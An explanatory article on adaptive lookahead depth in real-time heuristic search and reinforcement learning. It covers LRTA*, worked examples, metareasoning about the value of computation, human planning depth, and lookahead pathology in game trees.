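# Adaptive lookahead depth in planning agents: how far to search in each state, and how search depth interacts with learning

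## How a lookahead agent chooses an action

Lookahead search lets an agent choose actions in problems too large to solve completely before acting. The agent simulates its next few actions, roughly estimates how far each state it could reach is from the goal, and takes the action that leads toward the most promising one. Chess programs, pathfinding routines in video games, and many systems in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, work this way. The number of actions the agent looks ahead is its lookahead depth, d. Most methods use the same d in every state. An adaptive method chooses d separately for each state, because the estimates are less accurate in some states than in others.

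Much of the subject grew out of real-time heuristic search, a branch of artificial intelligence that dates from the late 1980s. "Real-time" means that the planning time before each action has an upper limit that does not grow with the size of the problem. Video games are the standard example. *Dynamic Control in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Bulitko, Luštrek and colleagues, 2008) reports that the game company BioWare allowed 1 to 3 milliseconds for all the units computing paths at the same moment. The classic algorithm A* finds a cheapest path all the way to the goal before the first move. It cannot guarantee meeting such a limit because its search gets longer as the map gets larger, so a real-time agent has to move before it knows the whole route.

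### States, costs and estimates

A search problem consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a positive cost for each action. On a game map, a state is a free cell and an action is a step to a neighbouring cell. One or more states are goals, and the agent's task is to reach a goal at a low total cost.

The agent does not know h*(s), the true cost of the best path from state s to the goal, so it uses a heuristic value h(s), an estimate it can compute quickly. *Learning in Real-Time Search* (Bulitko and Lee, 2006) uses the length that the shortest path would have if every cell on the map were free. Walls never shorten a path, so this estimate is never too high, and a heuristic with that property is called admissible. A heuristic is consistent if, in addition, no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Whether a heuristic is consistent or only admissible determines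 whether the algorithm below can get stuck.

Expanding a state means generating all the states that one action can reach from it. Researchers measure planning effort by counting expansions, because the count does not depend on the computer's speed. The frontier is the set of states at the edge of the searched area, where the agent stops searching and uses heuristic values. An update, or backup, replaces a state's stored value with a better one computed from the states below it in the search.

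### Learning Real-Time A*

The basic algorithm is Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*). Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1988), introduced it, though later papers usually cite his journal article, *Real-time heuristic search* (1990). His idea was to bring two habits of chess programs, a limited search horizon and a firm commitment to each move, into problems with only one agent. LRTA* repeats one cycle until the agent stands on the goal:

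1. Starting from the current state s, expand outwards to depth d. The states exactly d actions away form the frontier. A goal nearer than that also counts as frontier.
2. For each frontier state, add the cost g of the cheapest path from s to the state's heuristic value h. Pick the frontier state with the lowest g + h.
3. Store that lowest sum as the new h(s).
4. Take one step towards the chosen frontier state.

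In the second step, g is exact and h is an estimate, so a deeper search makes more of the sum exact. In the fourth step, the agent takes only the first of the d actions on its path. Korf's reason was that the values are estimates, and the next search, which reaches farther, may recommend a different second move.

The third step, which updates the stored value, keeps the agent from wandering forever. A heuristic depression is a region where stored values are too low compared with their surroundings. The agent stays there until its updates have raised the values enough to let it out. Korf's earlier algorithm, Real-Time A* (RTA*), stored the second-best sum instead of the best. That value suits an agent that has just taken the best way out of the state, but on a later trip it can be too high and steer the agent away from a good route. LRTA* stores the best sum so that its values stay valid from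 one trip to the next.

### An example with eight states

Consider two corridors of four cells each, with a wall between them that is open only at the left end.

```
A - B - C - D
|  ==========  (wall)
E - F - I - G
```

The agent starts at D and must reach G. Every move costs 1. G is directly below D, but a wall separates them, so the only route is a line through all eight cells, D-C-B-A-E-F-I-G. The heuristic is the number of moves to G if the wall were removed.

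| State | D | C | B | A | E | F | I | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic value h | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True cost h* | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

D, C and B form a heuristic depression. With d = 1, the agent compares only its immediate neighbours, and we assume it breaks ties in favour of the one nearer D.

| Move | From | Sum via the neighbour nearer D | Sum via the neighbour nearer G | Stored value | To |
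|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | 3 | 1 → 3 | C |
| 2 | C | 4 | 4 | 2 → 4 | D |
| 3 | D | none | 5 | 3 → 5 | C |
| 4 | C | 6 | 4 | 4 | B |
| 5 | B | 5 | 5 | 3 → 5 | C |
| 6 | C | 6 | 6 | 4 → 6 | D |
| 7 | D | none | 7 | 5 → 7 | C |
| 8 | C | 8 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 9 | B | 7 | 5 | 5 | A |
| 10 | A | 6 | 4 | 4 | E |
| 11 | E | 5 | 3 | 3 | F |
| 12 | F | 4 | 2 | 2 | I |
| 13 | I | 3 | 1 | 1 | G |

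The agent moves back and forth among D, C and B until their values reach the true costs of 7, 6 and 5, and then goes directly to the goal. It makes 13 moves, with one expansion per move, and six of its updates raise a value.

With d = 4 the first search already looks past the open end of the wall.

| Move | From | Frontier sums | Stored value | To | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | E: 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 → 7 | C | 4 |
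| 2 | C | F: 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 → 6 | B | 5 |
| 3 | B | I: 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 → 5 | A | 6 |
| 4 | A | G: 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 | E | 7 |
| 5 | E | G: 3 + 0 = 3; D: 4 + 7 = 11 | 3 | F | 6 |
| 6 | F | G: 2 + 0 = 2; C: 4 + 6 = 10 | 2 | I | 5 |
| 7 | I | G: 1 + 0 = 1; B: 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | G | 4 |

This agent takes the shortest path, seven moves, but uses 37 expansions. Only three of its updates raise a value. The expansion count assumes that each search runs to its full depth even after it finds G.

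These tables show both the planning before each action and the length of the path. Bulitko and Lee combine the two by multiplying the path length by a "planning speed" v, the number of states the agent could consider in the time that one unit of travel takes, and adding the planning. Counting expansions as the planning gives totals of 13 + 13v for depth 1 and 37 + 7v for depth 4, so depth 4 is better once v exceeds 4. For a physical robot, v is very large. Bulitko and Lee give the example of a robot dog whose computer may be able to consider 10,000 states while the dog walks one foot.

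Depths 2 and 3 also produce the seven-move path, with 19 and 29 expansions, so most of the expansions at depth 4 are unnecessary here. At depth 1, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it broke them towards G, it would also reach the goal in seven moves, with only seven expansions. That would be luck, since the agent can't tell from tied values which way is right. At depth 2 and above, it never meets a tie on this map.

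### Whether the agent always arrives

Korf proved that RTA* finds the goal if there are finitely many states, all costs are positive and the agent can get to a goal from every state, and he stated that the same proof covers LRTA*. For depth 1, suppose the agent circles forever through some set of states without reaching the goal. When it leaves the state with the lowest stored value, the next state has a value at least as high, and the agent stores that value plus the cost of the move for the state it is leaving. The lowest value in the circle therefore rises on every round. Eventually, moving to some state outside the circle has a lower estimated cost, so the agent leaves the circle.

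Repeated trips also improve the route. If the initial heuristic is admissible and the agent breaks ties at random, the stored values along every optimal path from its starting states eventually become exact. In the eight-state example, one trip is enough at depth 1 (with ties broken towards D) and at depth 4, and the second trip takes seven moves in both cases.

Korf's original LRTA* can loop forever when the lookahead depth d is above 1 and the heuristic is admissible but not consistent, as Thomas and Ruml (2026) pointed out in *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search*. Korf's proof requires the value stored in the state the agent leaves to be strictly higher than the value of the state it enters. RTA* guarantees this, but LRTA* does not under these conditions. Their counterexample has six states in a row with heuristic values 5, 1, 3, 3, 1, 5, and the goal can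 be reached through either end. An agent on the fourth state with d = 2 compares the second state (2 + 1 = 3) with the sixth (2 + 5 = 7). It picks the second, stores 3, which leaves the fourth state's value unchanged, and steps to the third state. There it faces the mirror image of the same choice and steps back, so it moves between these two states forever.

A rule called pathmax fixes this by using the largest g + h found anywhere along the path, not just the one at its end. The path from the fourth state to the second passes through the third, where the sum is 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent stores 4 instead of 3. The stored values now rise, and the agent gets out. Bulitko and colleagues build pathmax into their version of LRTA*. The problem does not arise in the eight-state example because the heuristic there is consistent.

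Thomas and Ruml split every algorithm in this family into three stages: lookahead, learning and commitment. Search depth is part of the lookahead stage, but the algorithms also differ in the other two. LRTA* updates only the agent's current state. Local Search Space LRTA* (LSS-LRTA*), a later algorithm in the family by Sven Koenig and Xiaoxun Sun, updates every state it has expanded, and in its original form it follows the whole path to the chosen frontier state before searching again. Applied to the first depth-4 search from D, its learning rule would correct D, C and B at once, whereas LRTA* needs three searches. *Real-Time Adaptive A** (Koenig and Likhachev, 2006) updates all expanded states with a formula that is faster to compute, which leaves more time for search but gives slightly less accurate values.

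### What depth buys on larger problems

Bulitko and Lee measured both costs on 1,000 pathfinding problems from five maps of the game *Baldur's Gate*. Their agents started without knowing the maps and repeated each trip until the stored values stopped changing. The travel cost is the total over all those trips.

| Algorithm | Delay before the first move | Total travel cost |
|---|---|---|
| LRTA*, d = 1 | 0.05 ms | 9,346 |
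| LRTA*, d = 3 | 0.26 ms | 7,795 |
| LRTA*, d = 5 | 0.38 ms | 6,559 |
| LRTA*, d = 7 | 0.68 ms | 5,405 |
| LRTA*, d = 9 | 0.92 ms | 4,423 |
| A* | 3.09 ms | 159 |

The times in milliseconds were measured on a 2 GHz computer of the time, so only their ratios are still very informative. Going from depth 1 to depth 9 roughly halves the travel and makes the first delay about 18 times longer. A* travels far less than the agent does at any of these depths, but its delay grows with the size of the problem.

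Korf's results on sliding-tile puzzles show the same trend for single solutions instead of repeated trips. In the 8-puzzle (eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 frame), a search 10 moves deep generated 92 states per move and gave solutions of 42 moves on average, twice the optimal 21. In the 15-puzzle, the agent needed a depth of 22 and 2,622 states per move to come within the same factor of two, with 106 moves against an optimal 53. These are averages over many problems, and a deeper search can make the decision worse on a particular problem.

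### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes the same kind of agent in different terms. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of landing in each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value function of a policy, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows that policy, and V*(s) is the value under the best policy. Costs become negative rewards, so a learned estimate of V* serves as the heuristic with the sign reversed.

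In d-step lookahead the agent scores each possible first action a by the best it can do over d steps, and then relies on its estimate. Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead*, write the score as follows, except that they use the letter h for the depth:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{d-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^d V(s_d)\right]$$

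Here r_t is the reward at step t, s_d is the state after d steps, E is the expected value, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions after a. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The sum corresponds to g and the last term to the heuristic value at the frontier, except that the maximum also covers paths that double back. In the eight-state example, with a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, the path from D to E scores −4 − 3 = −7 at depth 4, the same total as in LRTA*. Going back and forth along D-C-D-C-D scores higher, at −4 − 1 = −5, because it ends on D's own over-optimistic estimate. LRTA* excludes such paths because its frontier holds only states at least d actions away, apart from the goal.

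When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent has no single frontier state to head for, so it maximizes over ways of reacting to what happens, not over fixed paths. Uncertainty also increases the computation that search requires. Even without it, a full tree of depth d with A actions per state has A^d branches. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, avoid much of this computation by first listing the states the agent can reach within d steps and then working backwards through the list, so the work grows in proportion to the number of reachable states. On an open grid with eight moves per cell, depth 4 gives 4,096 action sequences but at most 81 different cells.

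The closest counterpart of LRTA* is real-time dynamic programming, which Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh published in 1995. The agent looks one step ahead, stores the best expected sum as the value of its current state, takes the action that gives that sum, and repeats. Bulitko and Lee describe the original LRTA* as the special case with no chance involved. Admissibility also carries over. In the version that Efroni and colleagues analyse, the initial values are at least as high as the true ones, which is optimistic about rewards in the same way that a cost estimate that is never too high is optimistic about costs.

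## Why search effort should vary from state to state

In the eight-state example, the agent needs a second step of search only in state C. Searching one step ahead everywhere takes 13 moves and 13 expansions, and searching two steps ahead everywhere takes seven moves and 19 expansions. Searching two steps ahead in C and one step ahead everywhere else takes seven moves and nine expansions. From D, the agent can only go to C. In C, a one-step search gives a tie, 4 against 4. A two-step search reaches A, raises C's stored value from 2 to 6, and sends the agent on to B. From there, one step of search is enough until the agent reaches G.

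Picking out C is easy with a view of the whole map, but the agent doesn't have one, so it would need a way to tell, with little computation, that C deserves a second step. Before real-time search existed, economists and statisticians were already studying the more general question of how long an agent should think before it acts when thinking uses up time or other resources.

### From "good enough" to the value of a computation

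In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that an agent set an aspiration level, the payoff it would count as satisfactory, then examine its options one after another and take the first that reaches that level. This is easier than what economists of the time usually assumed of "economic man", who knows what each of his options would lead to and calculates which is best. Simon saw no evidence that people can make such calculations in any complex situation. He tried his procedure on two middle-game positions in chess. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10^24 legal lines of play, but by looking only for a clearly won position and a move that leads to it, he had to examine fewer than 100.

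Simon soon named this procedure satisficing, and the wider idea became known as bounded rationality. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, points out that people use that phrase in two ways. Some mean that humans fall short of an ideal standard, while others mean a different standard that treats an agent's limits as part of the problem it has to solve. The case for adaptive lookahead relies on the second meaning.

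A satisficing agent already varies its effort, because it stops early where a good move turns up quickly and keeps looking where none does. Simon added that the aspiration level should rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He also noted that an agent could calculate exactly how long to keep searching if it could measure its payoffs and the effort of finding options in the same unit. But he thought that agents generally do not know how much effort finding options takes, so he kept to the simpler procedure.

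In 1968, J. E. Matheson noted that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem, and the British statistician I. J. Good independently proposed that a chess program could control its search on this basis (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012, *Selecting Computations*). Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this decision problem optimally before they act. Type I rationality means maximizing the expected payoff as if thinking used no time or other resources.

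Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into working programs in the late 1980s. Their central quantity is the value of computation, the expected gain in the quality of the action finally taken minus the cost of computing. Write μ_i for the payoff that the agent currently expects from action i, and c for the cost of a computation. If the agent can do one more computation and must then act, its value is

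$$\text{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i \text{ afterwards}\right] - \max_i \mu_i \text{ now} - c$$

The expected value averages over all the results the computation might give. A single result may raise or lower the estimate for the agent's currently preferred action, a, but on average the estimate stays the same. The first two terms therefore differ only because of results that would make the agent switch to another action. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used an estimate of this kind to choose search steps in the board game Othello. Their program, MGSS*, soundly beat a conventional search that used the same evaluation function, and it expanded significantly fewer positions.

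### The argument and its premises

For a lookahead agent, the argument for varying the depth has four premises:

1. Search costs something.
2. Search helps only if it may change what the agent does.
3. The chance that it will do so differs from state to state.
4. The agent can estimate this difference for less than it saves by knowing it.

If all four hold, an agent that searches further in states where search is more likely to change its action should do better than one that spreads the same effort evenly.

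Planning usually uses up something the agent needs, such as energy or time. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a drone, which has to work against gravity while it plans. In a video game, planning for one unit uses time that the others could have used. But a program that has a fixed time for each move and can't carry unused time over gains nothing by stopping early, so it should search until the time runs out.

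The best way to search also depends on the kind of time limit. Icard describes a mail-sorting machine that Russell and Devika Subramanian analysed. It has several neural networks for reading postal codes, and the more accurate ones may take longer. If the machine knows its deadline, it should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If the next parcel may arrive at any moment, it can do better by running several faster networks in order of increasing accuracy. An agent that searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3 guards against sudden interruption in the same way.

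Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculated how strongly a time penalty affects how long an agent should think. In one of their models, the best answer found after t seconds is worth 1 − e^(−kt), where k is how fast thinking improves the answer, and each second subtracts c from that value. The best time to stop is ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds. Doubling c to 0.08 cuts it to 2.23 seconds.

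Almost by definition, search helps only by changing the action, and this can rule out much of an agent's search effort. In the eight-state example, the agent that looked four steps ahead made 22 of its 37 expansions in A, E, F and I, where one step of search already gives the right move. If the agent stores what it finds, though, a search that leaves the present action unchanged can still improve a later one. LRTA* stores a value after every search, and many game programs reuse simulations from earlier moves. Hay and colleagues note that counting this later benefit would require a nontrivial extension of their theory.

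Horvitz and Breese's formula also shows why the best search time differs between states. Suppose the cost stays at 0.04 per second and only k, which sets how quickly thinking improves the answer, varies. The agent should stop after 5.1 seconds if k = 0.5, after 9.2 seconds if k = 0.1, and after 4.5 seconds if k = 0.05. If k is 0.04 or less, it should not think at all. So states of middling difficulty deserve the most search. In the easiest states the agent soon has a good answer, and in the hardest ones search improves the answer too slowly to justify the time.

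How much an agent can gain from these differences depends on the domain. Lin and colleagues measure the potential gain with the "metareasoning gap", and their methods for deciding when to think did best where the gap was large. If the heuristic is about equally reliable in every state, a well-chosen fixed depth may do almost as well as an adaptive one.

The hardest premise to defend is that an agent can estimate the benefit of further search with little computation. Lin and colleagues proved that deciding optimally when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself, but an agent that could solve its planning problem would not need limited lookahead. Setting up the exact calculation may even require running the planner to the end, because the agent needs to know how more planning would change its choice. The premise can therefore hold only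 for approximations, and it remains to be seen how large the errors of a fast approximation are.

### Thinking as a decision problem of its own

To study this, Hay and colleagues describe the choice of how much to think as a Markov decision process, which they call a metalevel decision problem. It has these parts:

- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have given so far. It describes the agent's information, and the agent's position in the world does not change.
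- In each state the agent can do another computation or stop.
- Each computation costs c. Its result joins the list, and the agent has probabilities for what that result will be.
- Stopping pays max_i μ_i, the expected payoff of the action that looks best at that point.

For a lookahead agent, the actions are moves to neighbouring states, and a computation could be expanding one node or searching one level deeper. The value of a search strategy is the expected payoff of the action it selects, minus c times the expected N, where N is the number of computations before the agent stops and c is the penalty for each one.

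One result holds for every problem of this form. Let U_i be the true payoff of action i. For an agent that thinks optimally,

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i\right)$$

The difference in brackets is the value of perfect information, meaning how much better the agent would expect to do if it knew all the true payoffs before choosing. The agent could stop at once and collect max_i μ_i on average, so thinking optimally must yield at least that much after subtracting the cost of thinking. No amount of thinking can lead to a better choice, on average, than knowing the true payoffs. The total cost of thinking, c times the expected N, therefore can't exceed the value of perfect information.

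If an agent expects perfect information to save it two moves in some state, and it counts 20 expansions as equal to one move, it should make at most 40 expansions there on average. In a state where it is certain which move is best, perfect information would save it no moves, so it should make no expansions. The upper limit varies from state to state, though it is often far above the number of expansions an optimal agent would make.

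The limit applies to the average, not to every case. Hay and colleagues give an example with two options. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. Its beliefs depend only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, an optimal agent keeps simulating the uncertain option as long as this difference is −1, 0 or 1. The difference can keep returning to 0, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough, but long runs are very unlikely and the agent eventually stops with probability 1.

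### The one-step rule and why it stops too early

An exact solution is usually infeasible, so the standard shortcut is the one-step rule, which Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy. The agent assumes that it can do at most one more computation before acting. It calculates the value of each available computation and does the best one if its value is positive. Otherwise, it stops computing and acts. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption and showed that it does not hold in general, although MGSS* did well with it.

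The one-step rule fails because it often takes more than one result to change which action an agent chooses. Suppose one action is known to be worth 0.7. A second action is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its expected payoff is 0.5. Each simulation of it subtracts 0.005 from the agent's payoff. One simulated success raises the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. No single simulation can change the choice, so an agent using the one-step rule stops simulating.

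After two successes, however, the estimate is 3/4, and the agent should switch. Two successes in a row have a probability of 1/3 and improve the payoff by 0.05, so the expected gain is about 0.017. The agent needs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so simulating subtracts 0.0075 from the payoff on average. The expected gain is larger, so the agent should simulate, but the one-step rule fails to show this.

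Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule never keeps an agent computing when an optimal agent would stop, but it can make the agent stop too early. Stopping under the rule is proven optimal only if the rule would also stop in every state of information that the agent could reach by computing further. This condition fails in the example, because after one success the agent would continue under the rule.

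Where the condition does hold, it limits the number of simulations. With one option of known worth λ and one with an unknown success rate, as in the example, another simulation is worth at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3) before subtracting its cost c, where n is the number of simulations so far. Once this bound falls to c, neither the next simulation nor any later one is worth more than its cost, so an optimal agent also stops. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.005, it makes at most 39 simulations.

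Hay and colleagues also propose a compromise, the blinkered policy, in which the agent considers any number of further computations but assumes they all concern the same action. This policy would find the two-simulation plan above. On simulated problems with 25 options, the one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change the choice. The blinkered policy did significantly better than every other method they tried. However, it requires each computation to be informative about only one action, which is a strong assumption for search on a map, where the paths that follow different moves often meet.

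### The same computation can be worth more or less

An agent also has to choose where to search. Hay and colleagues show with a small example that it can't, in general, do this by giving each possible computation a fixed score and always doing the one with the highest. The agent has three options. U1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and U2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75. Both values of each option are equally likely, so U1 is worth 0 on average and U2 is worth 1. The agent already knows what the third option is worth. Finding out the exact value of either U1 or U2 lowers the agent's utility by 0.2.

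Suppose the third option is worth very little, so the agent would take U2 if it had to choose now. Looking at U1 has an even chance of revealing 1.5, which is 0.5 better than U2's average. That look therefore gains 0.25 on average, or 0.05 after subtracting 0.2 for looking. Looking at U2 can't change the choice, because U2 beats U1's average of 0 even if it turns out to be worth 0.25, so the agent would lose 0.2 by looking.

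Now suppose the third option is worth 1. Looking at U1 still nets 0.05, but looking at U2 is now useful because the agent can take the third option if U2 is bad. If U2 is worth 1.75, the agent gains 0.75, and if it is worth 0.25, the agent takes the third option and loses nothing. These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected gain is 0.375, or 0.175 after subtracting the 0.2 penalty for looking.

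These are one-step values. The table also gives the values for an agent that can look again after the first result. All values are measured relative to stopping immediately.

| Third option worth | U1 first, one step | U1 first, full value | U2 first, one step | U2 first, full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1375 | 0.175 | 0.2 |

The order reverses either way. The full value of starting with U2 is slightly positive even when the third option is poor, because the agent can then look at U1 only if the result for U2 is disappointing. The one-step rule also switches to U2 too late. Starting with U2 is better once the third option is worth more than 0.4, but the rule selects U1 until that value reaches 0.75.

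Metareasoning differs from the bandit problem, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses among uncertain options and receives a real payoff each time. John Gittins proved that in one standard version of that problem, the best policy can score each option using only that option's own record. But for a searching agent, the value of expanding states below one move depends on how good the other moves look, so the agent has to reassess that value as it searches.

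### Close calls and endless deliberation

Whether an agent should keep computing depends on its other options in a fairly regular way. Suppose an agent in a given state of information gains an extra option whose value it knows exactly. Hay and colleagues proved that further computation is optimal only if this value lies within a certain interval, and that the interval, if there is one, always contains the agent's current best estimate. If the known option is far better than the rest, the agent should take it. If it is far worse, the agent should do what it would have done without it. In the three-option example, that means looking at U1, so the interval there has no lower end. Since the interval contains the current best estimate, if further computation is worthwhile for any value of the known option, it is also worthwhile when that value equals the best estimate. Further computation is therefore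 most likely to be worthwhile when the two are close.

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that, paradoxically, the more alike two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, but the less the choice can matter. An agent that thinks until it is sure would therefore spend most of its time on its least important decisions.

The paradox depends on treating options that seem equal as if they were equal. In state C of the eight-state example, the one-step estimates tie at 4, but going to D really takes 8 moves and going to B takes 6, so the agent needs to search further. If two options really are equal, an agent gets stuck only if it insists on certainty, and one that includes a penalty for computation soon stops. For example, take a known option worth 0.5 and an uncertain one whose estimate stays at 0.5. Another simulation is worth 0.083 at the start, 0.011 after 20 simulations and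 0.0024 after 100. With a penalty of 0.005 per simulation, even an optimal agent stops after at most 47.

That answer assumes that the agent can calculate these values without spending any time, so it is open to the regress objection. Working out how long to think takes time, so the agent should also work out how long to spend on that, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues reach the same point from their proof. Because exact metareasoning takes more computation than planning, the agent would have to divide its time between the two, which is a new and harder decision problem. Many people conclude that agents with limited resources should give up on optimizing, a view for which Icard cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

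Icard replies that the optimum is a standard for judging agents from the outside. He scores a program π by V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U is how well it does at its task and C is a penalty for the resources it uses to run. The agent doesn't have to calculate V or try to maximize it. If deliberation adds more to C than to U, the best-scoring programs don't deliberate. A satisficing program can also score well. This removes the logical problem but doesn't help a designer find a good program. Icard cites Iris van Rooij and others, who found that identifying the best program is often as hard as solving the task.

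Horvitz and Breese end the regress in practice by fixing how long the top level takes. Their agent calculates when to stop thinking from a short formula, which always takes the same time to evaluate, so it doesn't have to decide how long to spend on that calculation. In their example the calculation takes 0.01 seconds, against 9.16 seconds of thinking, and they include it in the total. However, the agent needs to know k, so somebody must have measured beforehand how quickly thinking improves the answer.

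Lin and colleagues use the one-step assumption instead. Their agent estimates the gain from one more round of planning, assuming it will never plan again after that round. It repeats the estimate at every step, so if it stops planning too early in one state, it can still start again in the next.

The regress objection also doesn't favor a fixed depth, because somebody has to choose that depth too, usually by trying several and keeping the best. A designer can choose an adaptive rule the same way, just once, before the agent starts. The rule is worth having if it beats the best fixed depth even after counting the computation the rule itself uses.

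### Whether people adapt how far they plan

People seem to adapt their search effort to the state, although the evidence is indirect. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million games. For each position, they measured how much the best move a chess engine finds at about depth 15 improves the chance of winning over the move it prefers at depth 1. Players thought longer where this gain was larger, under all 11 time limits. In ten-minute games, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds as the gain went from 0 to 0.4. The relationship was stronger among better players, but thinking time is not the same as depth. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, studied depth itself, using problems that required planning for between one and eight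 subgoals. Participants tended to start with the shallowest plan that was sufficient, and varied their depth between problems. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, inferred depth by fitting a search model to people's moves in a version of four-in-a-row. Depth increased over five sessions of practice. In a separate experiment with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, depth also increased with the time allowed, but the players did not play any better. The fitted model suggests that with more time they overlooked features of the board more often, which cancelled out the benefit of the deeper search.

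## When deeper search gives worse decisions

Searching deeper takes more computation, but it can also make the decision itself worse. For example, an agent may pick the best action when it looks one step ahead and a worse one when it looks two steps ahead. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. They first found it in mathematical models of two-player games, though it has proved uncommon in games such as chess. It is common in pathfinding, which gives an agent a second reason, besides saving computation, to choose its search depth state by state.

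### How errors grow in two-player games

In a two-player game the opponent chooses every other move, so a program can't simply look for the best path. The usual method is minimax search. The program looks d moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is for itself, and then works backwards. A position where the program is to move gets the highest value among its successors, and a position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest.

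Chess programs played better when they searched deeper. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently analysed why, and both arrived at models in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) summarizes a proof from his 1979 doctoral thesis that, for an infinite family of game trees, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

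In the simplest tree in that family, the player to move has two moves, one that keeps a forced win and one that loses. Every later position also offers two moves. Whoever is winning has exactly one move that keeps the win, and whoever is losing has only losing moves. Suppose the evaluation labels each position a win or a loss for the player, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

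Suppose a player must choose between a winning move and a losing move, and labels positions as wins or losses with 90% accuracy, with independent errors. At depth 1 the player labels the positions after the two moves and guesses if the labels match, which finds the winning move 90% of the time. At depth 2 the player labels the positions after the opponent's replies instead, and assumes the opponent will choose the reply that looks worse for the player. If both replies to the winning move leave the player winning, one wrong label makes that move look like a loss, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one reply to the losing move keeps the opponent winning and the other lets the player win, the move looks like a win only when the first label is wrong and the second is right, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The player's chance of picking the winning move is 1 minus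 the average of these two error rates, or 86%, compared with 90% at depth 1.

Repeating the calculation gives the values for deeper searches.

| Depth | Winning move looks lost | Losing move looks won | Player picks the winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 86% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 17.3% | 82.8% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 14.2% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 66.9% |
| 8 | 61.4% | 21.6% | 58.5% |

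As the search gets deeper, the two moves receive the same label more often, so the player has to guess more often and the last column falls towards 50%.

Deeper search can also hurt when the evaluation, unlike the artificial one, becomes more accurate toward the end of the game. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) studied a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and throwing one half away, and the last remaining square decides the winner. The natural evaluation is the number of ones left on the board, and it becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. Deeper search tended to help only when seven or fewer moves remained. In longer games it increasingly made the decision worse.

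### Why chess programs mostly escape

The squares in Pearl's game are independent, so two neighbouring positions may have nothing in common, whereas a move in chess usually leaves most of the position unchanged. Nau also built a version of Pearl's game in which neighbouring positions resemble each other, and the pathology disappeared.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) summarizes a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues that compared the main suspected causes of pathology. Pathology was more likely and more severe when positions offered many moves, when the evaluation could take only a few distinct values, and when nearby positions differed a lot. Luštrek's doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (2007), explains how these factors work together. Each minimax step keeps one value and discards the rest, which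 removes the highest and lowest values from the tree. If the evaluation has few values, soon only two are left, and the tree behaves like the win-or-loss model above. This happens faster when positions offer more moves and more slowly when neighbouring positions are similar.

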